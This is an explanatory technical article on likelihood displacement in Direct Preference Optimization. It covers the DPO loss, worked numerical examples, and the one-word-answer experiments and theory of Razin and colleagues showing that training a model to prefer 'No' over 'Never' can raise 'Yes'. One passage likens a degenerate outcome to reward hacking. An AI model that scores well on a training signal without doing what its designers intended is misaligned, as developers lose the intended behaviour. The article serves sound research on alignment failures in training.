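# Likelihood displacement in preference optimisation: does it make large language models adopt undesirable responses?

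## How preference training can lower the probability of the preferred response

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Developers use it after a model has learned to write and follow instructions, to make its answers fit people's preferences more closely. In many DPO runs, the model ends up giving the better responses less probability than it did before the training, even though the training loss has fallen as it should. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and in some small experiments it has gone to responses that mean the opposite of the better one. It is less clear whether likelihood displacement makes large models in general adopt undesirable responses, partly because it is hard to say what would count as an answer.

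### Language models and preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It computes the probability of each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, and the model answers a user by sampling from this distribution. Training changes the distribution but not the total, so one response can become more likely only if others become less likely.

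After pretraining on raw text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It trains on example responses, and the loss is the negative log probability of each example, so lowering the loss makes the examples more likely. Preference training follows, using triples of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response (many papers write "chosen" and "rejected"). Developers often sample two responses from the model itself and have people or another AI model pick the better one. Others take the pairs from an existing dataset.

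The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first uses such pairs to train a separate reward model to score preferred responses higher than dispreferred ones. A reinforcement learning algorithm then moves the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model. They began with the goal of the reinforcement learning step, which is a high reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, and wrote down its exact solution. For a reward $r$, the best possible model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

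$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses. But in the Bradley–Terry model, a common assumption about how raters choose, the chance that a rater picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In that difference $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities of the two responses in each pair:

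$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the dispreferred one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of such triples. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ given $x$ under the model in training, which has weights $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which DPO starts, normally the SFT model. Logarithms are natural, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer picks β, a positive number (0.1 is a common choice) that sets how strongly the original objective keeps the model close to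 the reference.

The implicit reward of a response is $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is positive if the response has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$, which falls whenever the margin widens. At the start of training the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

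A training step combines a push to make the preferred response more likely with a push to make the dispreferred one less likely. Rafailov and colleagues described the step intuitively as having both effects. But the preferred response can still become less likely, because both pushes act on the same weights and no term in the loss depends on the preferred response alone.

### Two outcomes with the same loss

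Suppose β is 0.1 and a prompt has only three possible responses: the two in the training pair and a third that never appears in the data.

| | Reference model | Outcome A | Outcome B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of preferred response | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of dispreferred response | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Probability of third response | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Implicit reward, preferred | 0 | 0.047 | −0.092 |
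| Implicit reward, dispreferred | 0 | −0.161 | −0.300 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.595 | 0.595 |

In both outcomes the preferred response has gone from 1.25 times as likely as the dispreferred one to ten times as likely. The loss depends only on that eightfold change in the ratio, so it is the same in both: 0.1 × log 8 is 0.208, and −log σ(0.208) is 0.595. Outcome A is what the developer wanted. In outcome B the preferred response has lost more than half of its probability, and the model now gives the third response 78% of the time. This resembles reward hacking, where a model scores well on a training signal without doing what its designers meant the signal to measure. Any split that makes the preferred response ten times as likely as the dispreferred one has the same loss, whether the preferred response has a probability of 0.9 or 0.001.

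The penalty in RLHF does distinguish outcome A from outcome B. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it covers all responses, including those that no rater has seen. It is 0.27 for outcome A and 1.36 for outcome B. DPO starts from an objective with that penalty, but its loss does not keep the protection when the set of pairs is limited. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that exactly the same loss follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset and does not constrain any others.

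Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a starker example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, where the reference model gives the third response zero probability. With a single training pair, the DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as the dispreferred response has zero probability. A model that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1, the dispreferred response 0 and the third response 0.9 is therefore optimal, although nine in ten of its answers would be a text that the reference model never produces. RLHF cannot produce this model, because the penalty for departing from the reference model would be infinite. This is a limiting case, since real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero. But Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a made-up task with eight prompts and eight responses, and DPO raised the probability of a response outside the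 preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. They traced the problem to the narrow coverage of preference data.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss against the two probabilities, with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is lowest where the dispreferred response is near zero, more or less regardless of the preferred one. It adds that the logarithm is steep near zero, which makes the loss more sensitive to the dispreferred probability. A small change in probability therefore lowers the loss most when it is taken from a dispreferred response that is already rare. In outcome A, taking another 0.01 from the dispreferred response would widen the margin more than ten times as much as giving 0.01 to the preferred response.

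Still, the loss shows only which end points are possible. It doesn't determine which one a training run will reach, because training adjusts weights that all responses share and cannot set each probability separately. Outcome B is possible under the loss, but experiments are needed to find out how often real runs end in something like it.

### Definition, and the two kinds

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the phenomenon its name and a formal definition. Write $\pi_{\text{init}}$ for the model before preference training and $\pi_{\text{fin}}$ for the model after it, and suppose that the training has lowered the loss on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Likelihood displacement has occurred if

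$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\text{fin}}(y^+\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\text{init}}(y^+\mid x),$$

that is, if the preferred responses have a lower log probability on average than they had at the start. Because this is an average, some preferred responses can gain while the dataset as a whole shows displacement. (For a single pair, the term means that its own preferred response has lost log probability.) The condition on the loss matters too, since it sets displacement apart from training that has simply failed. And the dispreferred response need not have overtaken the preferred one. In outcome B the preferred response is still ten times as likely, and in the experiments of Razin and colleagues it also stayed ahead.

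Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they reword it. They call it catastrophic when those responses are much worse, as when training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Outcome B could be either. Its loss is 0.595 whether the third response is a rewording of the preferred one, which the user would hardly notice, or a harmful answer, which would make the model dangerous on this prompt. In mathematics, almost any displacement counts as catastrophic because only a few responses are correct.

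Several groups reported the fall in the months before Razin and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in October 2024. Pal and colleagues described it in *Smaug* in February. By April, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) were calling it well observed in *From r to Q*. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses both fell while the margin between them grew. The same month, in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) reported that the rewards of preferred responses were below zero in a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics and code. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), also in April, reported in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* that the log probability of preferred solutions fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics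 problems.

### Four questions about large models

Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the exact impact of the fall is "not well known", but notes that developers still use methods of this family extensively in leading models. Researchers are also still discussing the causes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several groups that attribute the fall to pairs of similar responses but measure similarity in different ways, and Pipano and colleagues describe the theory as partial.

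The question of whether displacement happens in whole large models and makes them adopt undesirable responses combines four questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the next.

1. Does the log probability of preferred responses fall in large models? This is the easiest to check, because developers often record implicit rewards during training. When the reference model is also the starting model, a negative average reward on the preferred responses is the same thing as displacement, by the definition above. A developer who publishes that curve for a large model has answered the question for that run.

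2. Does the probability go to worse responses? Here the curve is of little use. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about $10^{-60}$, so the model would practically never have written that exact text, before training or after. What counts is the sort of answer it writes now, and to find that out somebody has to sample answers and judge them. Razin and colleagues concede that in general it is difficult to describe which responses gain. They also take the success of DPO in ordinary instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign there, and they do not claim that the catastrophic kind occurs everywhere.

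3. Does the change reach prompts outside the training set? An experiment that trains and tests a model on one prompt cannot say. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO on test data and reports that preferred and dispreferred responses both lost likelihood there as well. So the fall can carry over to data on which the model did not train. Whether worse answers carry over with it is a separate matter, since a fall on new prompts could be just as benign as a fall on old ones.

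4. Is displacement the cause, and not the content of the data? A model may behave worse after preference training simply because the pairs taught it to, for instance if raters liked answers that went along with unsafe requests. To pin the damage on displacement, one has to change the amount of displacement and keep the data fixed. Yuan and colleagues came fairly close to this. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with DPO and with two other methods, KTO and NCA, under which the preferred rewards stayed positive. The average score on their benchmarks fell from 46.5 to 44.5 with DPO, and rose to 48.8 with KTO and 48.1 with NCA, which is also the order of the final preferred rewards. This is suggestive, but the three methods differ in more than displacement, and three results are very few for a correlation. Yuan and colleagues themselves offer the link as a hypothesis.

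## Experiments with one prompt and one-word answers

With thousands of training pairs and long responses, it is hard to tell why a preferred response loses probability, or where that probability goes. Razin and colleagues therefore used a much simpler setting in which the fall still occurs, training on a single prompt with one token as the preferred answer and another as the dispreferred one. The model's next-token probabilities then show directly which answers have gained, so nobody has to sample and judge responses.

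### The set-up

Razin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts on whether the ends justify the means, taken from Persona, a dataset of statements that express some trait or opinion. Each prompt consists of the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" followed by a statement. One example they gave in a talk on the work is "Doing bad things is sometimes necessary in order to accomplish important goals".

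The experiments used three models, OLMo-1B from the Allen Institute for AI, Gemma-2B from Google and Llama-3-8B from Meta, with roughly one, two and eight billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT, with one pass over all 1,000 prompts. If a statement expressed the view that the ends justify the means, the target answer was picked at random from No, Never, Maybe and Perhaps. For other statements, it was picked at random from Yes, Yeah, Sure, Certainly and Absolutely. This imitates a developer who wants the model to reject a bad trait. If the model answered Yes after the next stage trained it to prefer No over Never, it would be agreeing with a view the developer wanted it to reject.

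In the next stage, Razin and colleagues ran 100 DPO steps on one randomly chosen prompt, with β at 0.1. They did this ten times for each pair of answers, varying the prompt. Learning rates five times as high and half as high gave similar results.

### Which answers gained

The table shows how far the probability of the preferred answer fell, averaged over runs, and which answers became more likely. A word with a space in front of it, or without its capital letter, is a different token and so counts as a different answer.

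| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred answer | Gainers with a similar meaning | Gainers with a different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no" | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" | none listed |
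| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no" | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure" | Maybe, No, Never |

The size of a fall in the preferred answer's probability is a poor guide to the harm it does, since the largest fall was also one of the most harmless. Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes" when trained to prefer it to "No", but by the last step the probability of lowercase "yes" had risen by 0.69 with a leading space and by 0.26 without one. The gains were just as harmless in the other two models when they were trained on the same pair.

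The catastrophic gains came from pairs in which both answers mean nearly the same thing. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No over Never, Yes became more likely, although it contradicts both. The content of the preference data cannot explain this gain, because neither answer in the pair supports agreeing with the statement. The gain has to do with how the model represents words.

"Catastrophic" is a fairly broad label here, though. Razin and colleagues sorted the words that gained probability by whether they were similar in meaning to the preferred answer or distinct from it, so Maybe counts as catastrophic when the preferred answer is Sure. They also selected the pairs as representative, and for Llama-3-8B the pair with similar meanings is Sure over Yes, so the No-over-Never result covers only the two smaller models.

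### The opposite answers gain early and then fade

The appendix lists the three tokens that had gained the most probability by steps 5, 25 and 100 of each run, and these lists make the result look much less dramatic. In OLMo-1B with No over Never, Yes had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, and it was among the top three in all eight runs that counted. No was also among the top gainers in four of those runs, so Yes did not grow only at the expense of No. By step 25, the main gains were instead for "no" and "No" with a space in front, at 0.90 and 0.09. That leaves about 0.01 for all other answers combined, including Yes.

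The effect is weaker in the other two models. In Gemma-2B, "No" itself had gained 0.82 by step 5. The token "yes" was a top gainer in only two of ten runs, with a gain of 0.004, and "Yeah" was a top gainer in only one, with a gain of 0.13. In Llama-3-8B, with "Sure" preferred over "Yes", the answers "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each a top gainer in one of five runs, with gains between 0.11 and 0.23. All of them had dropped off the list by step 25. With the standard recipe, then, the sharp rise in "Yes" occurs mostly in OLMo-1B, the smallest of the three models.

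The falls in the table also need correcting, because each is the largest drop from a peak to a later low within a run, whereas displacement is defined by comparing the end of training with the start. In OLMo-1B with Yes over No, the probability of Yes was above its starting value by 0.87 at step 5, 0.42 at step 25 and 0.18 at step 100. The preferred answer also finished above its starting value, on average, for both pairs in Gemma-2B (by 0.71 and 0.84) and for Sure over Yes in Llama-3-8B (by 0.86). So there was no displacement by the formal definition in four of the six rows, if training is taken to end at step 100. In the other two rows, the preferred answer fell to 0.01 and 0.03 and was almost never among the top gainers at the end.

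However, step 100 may not be the right point to look at. A developer with a large dataset usually trains on each pair only once or a few times, and Razin and colleagues ran a single epoch in their experiments on larger datasets. For any one pair, that is closer to five steps than to a hundred, though the comparison is loose because training on the other pairs also changes the weights. It would be a mistake to dismiss the early gains just because further training on the same prompt removes them.

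### Which explanations the experiment rules out

Earlier explanations of the fall relied on factors that this design excludes. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) stresses the model's capacity, the amount of data and the similarity of the two responses. In its experiment on a small artificial task, training with few prompts made the preferred responses more likely and the dispreferred ones less likely, but with more prompts the preferred responses became less likely too. Lack of capacity can hardly explain the fall when a model with a billion parameters has to learn one preference between two words. Pal and colleagues, in *Smaug*, had pointed to pairs of responses that differ in only a few tokens, but two different one-token answers have no tokens in common.

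Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues had given a different reason. If, after SFT, the model already produces responses exactly as often as they occur as preferred responses in the data, any change to the model must lower their average log probability. To test whether the fall depends on SFT, Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment on base models that had skipped it. They also repeated it with IPO, a related loss with a fixed target margin instead of an ever wider one. In the next table, each number is the largest fall in the probability of the preferred answer, and the brackets show the answers that gained probability and differ in meaning from the preferred one.

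| Model and pair | DPO after SFT | DPO without SFT | IPO after SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B, Yes over No | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| OLMo-1B, No over Never | 0.84 (Yes) | 0.13 | 0.87 (Yes, Sure) |
| Gemma-2B, Yes over No | 0.22 | 0.58 (Something) | 0.01 (Perhaps) |
| Gemma-2B, No over Never | 0.21 (yes, Yeah) | 0.10 (Yes) | 0.03 (Yeah, Sure) |
| Llama-3-8B, Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
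| Llama-3-8B, Sure over Yes | 0.59 (Maybe, No, Never) | 0.99 | 0.25 (Maybe, Perhaps) |

The preferred answer lost some probability in every case, so neither the SFT phase nor the specific form of the DPO loss is necessary for a fall. The falls under IPO were mostly smaller, but Razin and colleagues had to use a learning rate ten times lower to keep that training stable, so the sizes are not comparable. Answers with a different meaning gained probability in seven of the nine cases with similar pairs and in two of the nine with Yes over No, which is decent support for the idea that similar pairs are the dangerous ones. In the two Yes over No cases, the answers that gained were Something and Perhaps, not No.

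SFT seems to affect which models shift towards wrong answers. Without it, Yes was no longer a notable gainer in OLMo-1B, and Llama-3-8B shifted only to words such as "certain". But in Gemma-2B the effect became much stronger. By step 5, Yes was a top gainer in seven of ten runs, with an average gain of 0.40. One possible reason is that SFT had taught the models a short list of one-word answers, half of them affirmative, which made some wrong answers easier to reach. Razin and colleagues did not test this.

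The experiment shows that the probability of the preferred response can fall without many training examples, long answers, limited model capacity or SFT. These factors may still make the fall worse in practice. Razin and colleagues accept that adding training examples can do so, and their theory allows for it.

### Small samples and no trend with size

Razin and colleagues sensibly counted only runs in which the loss fell at every step, to rule out unstable training as the cause of the result. In the main experiment, 51 of the 60 runs passed, but for Sure over Yes only five of ten did, so that average covers only five prompts. All the prompts also concern the same trait.

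The results don't show a consistent effect of model size, although Llama-3-8B, the largest model, had the largest single fall. From the smallest model to the largest, the falls for Yes over No were 0.69, 0.22 and 0.96 after SFT; 0.15, 0.58 and 0.84 without SFT; and 0.15, 0.01 and 0.04 with IPO. Only the falls without SFT rise steadily with size. Even a consistent trend across three models would be weak evidence about size, because the models come from different developers and differ in their training data and vocabularies.

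### From one prompt to many

With larger datasets, results differ on whether preferred responses become less likely at all. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, an old model with about 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs from a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies. The average log probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 at the first epoch, or pass over the data, to −280.5 at epoch 100 and −308.3 at epoch 1,000. That of the dispreferred responses fell much further, from −258.9 to −436.9. However, 1,000 epochs is far more than any developer would use.

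Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, tracked the log probabilities of preferred and dispreferred summaries of held-out Reddit posts. Both rose during training in one case and fell in another, while the margin between them grew in each. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, preferred responses became less likely in Pythia-1.4B, trained on the AlpacaFarm dataset, but more likely in Mistral-7B, trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The paper attributes the rise to more distinct pairs, such as a GPT-4 answer against a GPT-3.5 answer, combined with enough model capacity. Since both the model and the dataset changed, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

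Preferred responses became less likely on AlpacaFarm, but a separate reward model still scored DPO higher on average than supervised training on those responses. An average can hide a few very bad answers, but this result is inconsistent with a model that widely gives answers opposite to those raters preferred.

The single-prompt experiment shows that DPO can raise the probability of an answer that contradicts both responses in a pair, even without bad data. The loss is the same for a model of any size, so this could also happen in a large model. The experiment does not show how often it would happen in a full run with many prompts, where the other pairs change the same weights and could cancel a stray gain for Yes or add to it. Razin and colleagues also did not report whether a model that had started to say Yes to one statement became more likely to agree with others. Their experiments on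 refusal training are closer to a full run, because the models trained on hundreds of prompts with full-length answers.

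## The explanation from how the model represents words and responses

Razin and colleagues trace the rise in the probability of Yes, when models were trained to prefer No over Never, to the vectors that a model uses to represent words and text. They derived formulas for how fast the probability of each answer changes during training. They used these formulas to build a score that should identify, before any training, which preference pairs cause displacement. The score did well in their own tests on models of up to eight billion parameters. But the formulas rely on strong simplifications, and they explain one-word answers much better than long ones.

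### From vectors to probabilities

A language model picks the next token in two stages. First, most of the network converts the prompt and the response so far into a list of numbers, or vector, usually a few thousand long. This vector is the hidden embedding of the text, $h$, and it changes with each token added to the response. The second stage uses a table that holds one vector of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for token $z$ is its unembedding, $W_z$, which does not depend on the text.

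To score a token as the next one, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This sum is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, and its value is the token's logit. An inner product is large when two long vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

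$$\pi(z\mid x) = \frac{e^{\langle W_z,\,h_x\rangle}}{\sum_{z'} e^{\langle W_{z'},\,h_x\rangle}}$$

Here $h_x$ is the hidden embedding of the prompt $x$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. When the logits change slightly, a token's log probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. So a token whose logit rises can still lose probability if the average rise is larger.

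### Two simplifying assumptions

Real training adjusts the network's weights, which changes the hidden embeddings in a way that depends on the architecture. No simple formula describes this change, so Razin and colleagues treat every hidden embedding as a free parameter that training adjusts directly, alongside the unembeddings. This assumption is called the unconstrained features model, and other researchers had already used it to study how classifiers represent their categories late in training.

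The second assumption is that training takes infinitely small steps, so that the parameters move smoothly in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest. Razin and colleagues justify this by noting that fine-tuning usually uses small learning rates. The assumption also simplifies the analysis, because the loss can then never rise, so any fall in the log probability of the preferred response is displacement by definition. Their experiments used the RMSProp optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the theory matches them only approximately, even at a very small learning rate.

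The results apply to any loss that depends only on the difference between the two log probabilities, which includes DPO and IPO.

### Which token gains, and when the preferred one loses

Take a single prompt with one token as the preferred answer, $y^+$, and another as the dispreferred one, $y^-$. To widen the gap between them, training moves the hidden embedding of the prompt in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. In other words, it adds some of the preferred token's unembedding and subtracts some of the dispreferred token's. But every token in the vocabulary gets its logit from the same hidden embedding, so all the other logits move too. Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues gives the result for any token $z$ outside the pair:

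$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x) = s\,\Big[\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle + c\Big]$$

The left side is the rate at which the log probability changes during training. The factor $s$ is positive and only sets the speed. For DPO it equals $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.05 at the start if β is 0.1, and it shrinks as the margin grows. Since $c$ is the same for all tokens outside the pair, the ranking of those tokens by rate of change depends only on the inner product. Among them, the log probability rises fastest for the token whose unembedding has the largest component in the direction from the dispreferred answer to the preferred one, even if that token is not similar in meaning to either answer.

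Theorem 1 deals with the preferred token itself. In its exact form, with $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the current probabilities of the two answers, it is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi^+ = s\,\Big[\,m \;-\; (1-\pi^+ +\pi^-)\,\langle W_{y^+},W_{y^-}\rangle \;-\! \sum_{z\neq y^+,\,y^-}\!\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle\Big],$$

$$m = (1-\pi^+)\,\|W_{y^+}\|^2 + \pi^-\,\|W_{y^-}\|^2 + (1-\pi^+ +\pi^-)\,\|h_x\|^2,$$

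where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector.

The term $m$ is never negative, so it can only raise the preferred token's probability. Its first two parts come from changes in the hidden embedding, and the last comes from changes in the unembeddings.

The next term contains the inner product of the two answers' unembeddings. If the vectors for No and Never point in similar directions, this product is positive and the term pushes down the preferred token's probability. This makes precise the idea that similar pairs cause displacement. For a pair with opposing vectors, the product is negative and the term pushes that probability up.

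The final sum covers all other tokens. Any token that the update favours competes with the preferred token, and tokens that are already more probable have a larger effect. A token that the model would almost never write takes very little probability from the preferred token, even if it aligns perfectly with the update.

The preferred token loses probability only if the last two terms together outweigh $m$, so the theorem does not imply that this happens for every similar pair.

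### A toy case with three words

In a simplified example, a model has a vocabulary of only three words and represents each with two numbers, called its unembedding. The first number places the word on a scale from denial to agreement, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at 1. The second represents something that No and Never share and Yes lacks. The hidden embedding of the prompt is (2.77, 7.22), and for now training can change this vector but not the unembeddings.

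| | No (preferred) | Never (dispreferred) | Yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unembedding | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Logit | 4.45 | 1.67 | 2.77 |
| Probability | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Rate of change of the logit | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Rate of change of the log probability | −0.25 | −1.25 | +1.75 |
| Probability once the hidden embedding has moved by 1 | 0.415 | 0.010 | 0.575 |

(The rates leave out the speed factor $s$.)

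The update direction is No minus Never, which is (−1, 1) − (−2, 1) = (1, 0). The part that the two words share cancels, and the remainder points towards agreement because No is a milder denial than Never and so lies closer to Yes on this scale. The logit of Yes therefore rises while the other two fall. The average change, weighted by probability, is 0.80 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−2) + 0.15 × 1 = −0.75. Subtracting this average from each logit's change gives the change in log probability, which falls for No, falls five times as fast for Never, and rises for Yes.

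Theorem 1 gives the same figure for No. The first two parts of $m$ add up to 0.65. The similarity of No and Never subtracts 0.75 and the competition from Yes subtracts 0.15, which leaves −0.25. After the hidden embedding moves one unit, No is about 44 times as likely as Never, up from 16 times. The loss has therefore gone down as it should, but Yes is now the most likely answer.

The result is very different when the two responses have opposite meanings. Training the same model to prefer Yes over No gives an update direction of (2, −1). The log probability of Yes then rises at a rate of 4.35, while those of No and Never fall at rates of 0.65 and 2.65.

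### The hidden embedding has to move

If training can instead change the unembeddings but not the hidden embedding, it adds some of $h_x$ to the vector for No, subtracts the same amount from the vector for Never and leaves the vector for Yes unchanged. The logit of No rises, the logit of Never falls, and the logit of Yes stays the same. Proposition 3 of Razin and colleagues states more generally that, for one prompt with one-token answers and a fixed hidden embedding, the preferred token cannot lose probability. They use this result to argue against a rival explanation, the squeezing effect, whose original analysis covers exactly this case.

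In real training the hidden embeddings and the unembeddings both move, and the result depends on their lengths. In the toy case, letting the unembeddings move adds 0.25 times the squared length of the hidden embedding, or about 15, to the rate for No. This is much larger than the −0.25 from before, so No would rise and Yes would fall. But the lengths in the toy case are arbitrary. Making the unembeddings three times as long and the hidden embedding a third as long would leave every logit and probability unchanged, but the rate would then be about −0.6 for No and +10.8 for Yes, even with both sets of vectors free to move.

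So the formulas allow displacement but do not guarantee it. In a real network, the hidden embeddings change through updates to many layers of shared weights, and there is no reason why they should change at the rate implied by treating them as free parameters. The evidence that the downward terms can outweigh the others comes from training runs in which the probability of the preferred answer fell.

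The vectors themselves also provide some evidence for this explanation. In their main single-prompt experiment, Razin and colleagues split the update direction into a part along the preferred token's unembedding and a part at right angles to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six combinations of model and token pair. In the most extreme case, Gemma-2B with No preferred over Never, the part along No's unembedding had length 0.16 and the perpendicular part had length 3.14. Earlier research had found that directions in this space correspond to aspects of meaning, so a large movement at right angles to No could favour words that are unrelated or opposed to it.

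This measurement does not separate harmful pairs from harmless ones, though. For Yes over No, the lengths were 0.94 and 2.57 in Gemma-2B and 1.53 and 2.01 in OLMo-1B, and in both runs the probability went to other forms of "yes". For Sure over Yes in Llama-3-8B, where Maybe, No and Never gained, the lengths were almost equal, at 0.67 and 0.71. A long sideways part makes a harmful gain possible, but whether one occurs depends on which words lie in that direction.

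### What other training pairs add

For one-token answers, the theory also covers the effect of the other pairs in a dataset. Each other pair, with prompt $\tilde{x}$ and answers $\tilde{y}^+$ and $\tilde{y}^-$, pushes on the preferred answer to $x$ in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, multiplied by a coefficient

$$\alpha = \mathbb{1}[y^+=\tilde{y}^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+=\tilde{y}^-] + \pi(\tilde{y}^-\mid x) - \pi(\tilde{y}^+\mid x),$$

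where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Razin and colleagues found that the inner products were all positive for the Persona prompts in the three models they tested. The sign of α then decides the direction of the push.

With the toy probabilities, and No as the preferred answer to $x$, a second prompt for which No is also preferred over Never has α = 1 + 0.05 − 0.80 = 0.25 and so helps No. A prompt for which Yes is preferred over No has α = −1 + 0.80 − 0.15 = −0.35 and hurts No, as expected, since it contradicts the first pair. A prompt for which Yes is preferred over Never also hurts No slightly, with α = 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10, although No does not appear in that pair. A dataset that repeats the same preference should therefore protect the preferred answer, while a mixed one can make displacement worse.

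This result depends heavily on the assumption that each prompt's hidden embedding is a free parameter. Under that assumption, training on one prompt cannot move the embedding of another, so preference pairs can influence each other only through the unembeddings. In a real network, all prompts share the weights that produce the embeddings, so training on one prompt can also change the embeddings of others. The theory leaves out this effect, which is probably the main way displacement spreads to prompts outside the training set.

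### Longer responses and the CHES score

A long response has many hidden embeddings, one for the text before each of its tokens. Theorem 3 covers this case, again for a single training pair, and assumes for simplicity that the two responses differ from the first token on. The terms of Theorem 1 for the first tokens remain, with some changes to $m$. New terms join them inside the bracket:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}\sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\big\langle h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\,h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\big\rangle \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}\sum_{k'=1}^{|y^+|}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\big\langle h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\,h_{x,y^+_{<k'}}\big\rangle$$

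Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding of the prompt together with the first $k-1$ tokens of $y$. The first double sum compares every position in the preferred response with every position in the dispreferred one. The second compares the preferred response with itself. If the coefficients are positive, similarity between the two responses lowers the likelihood of the preferred response, and similarity within the preferred response raises it.

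Each coefficient is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at the two positions, and lies between −2 and 2. The prediction error at a position is $e_a$ minus the vector of the model's probabilities for all tokens, where $a$ is the token that actually comes next and $e_a$ is the vector with a 1 for $a$ and 0 for every other token.

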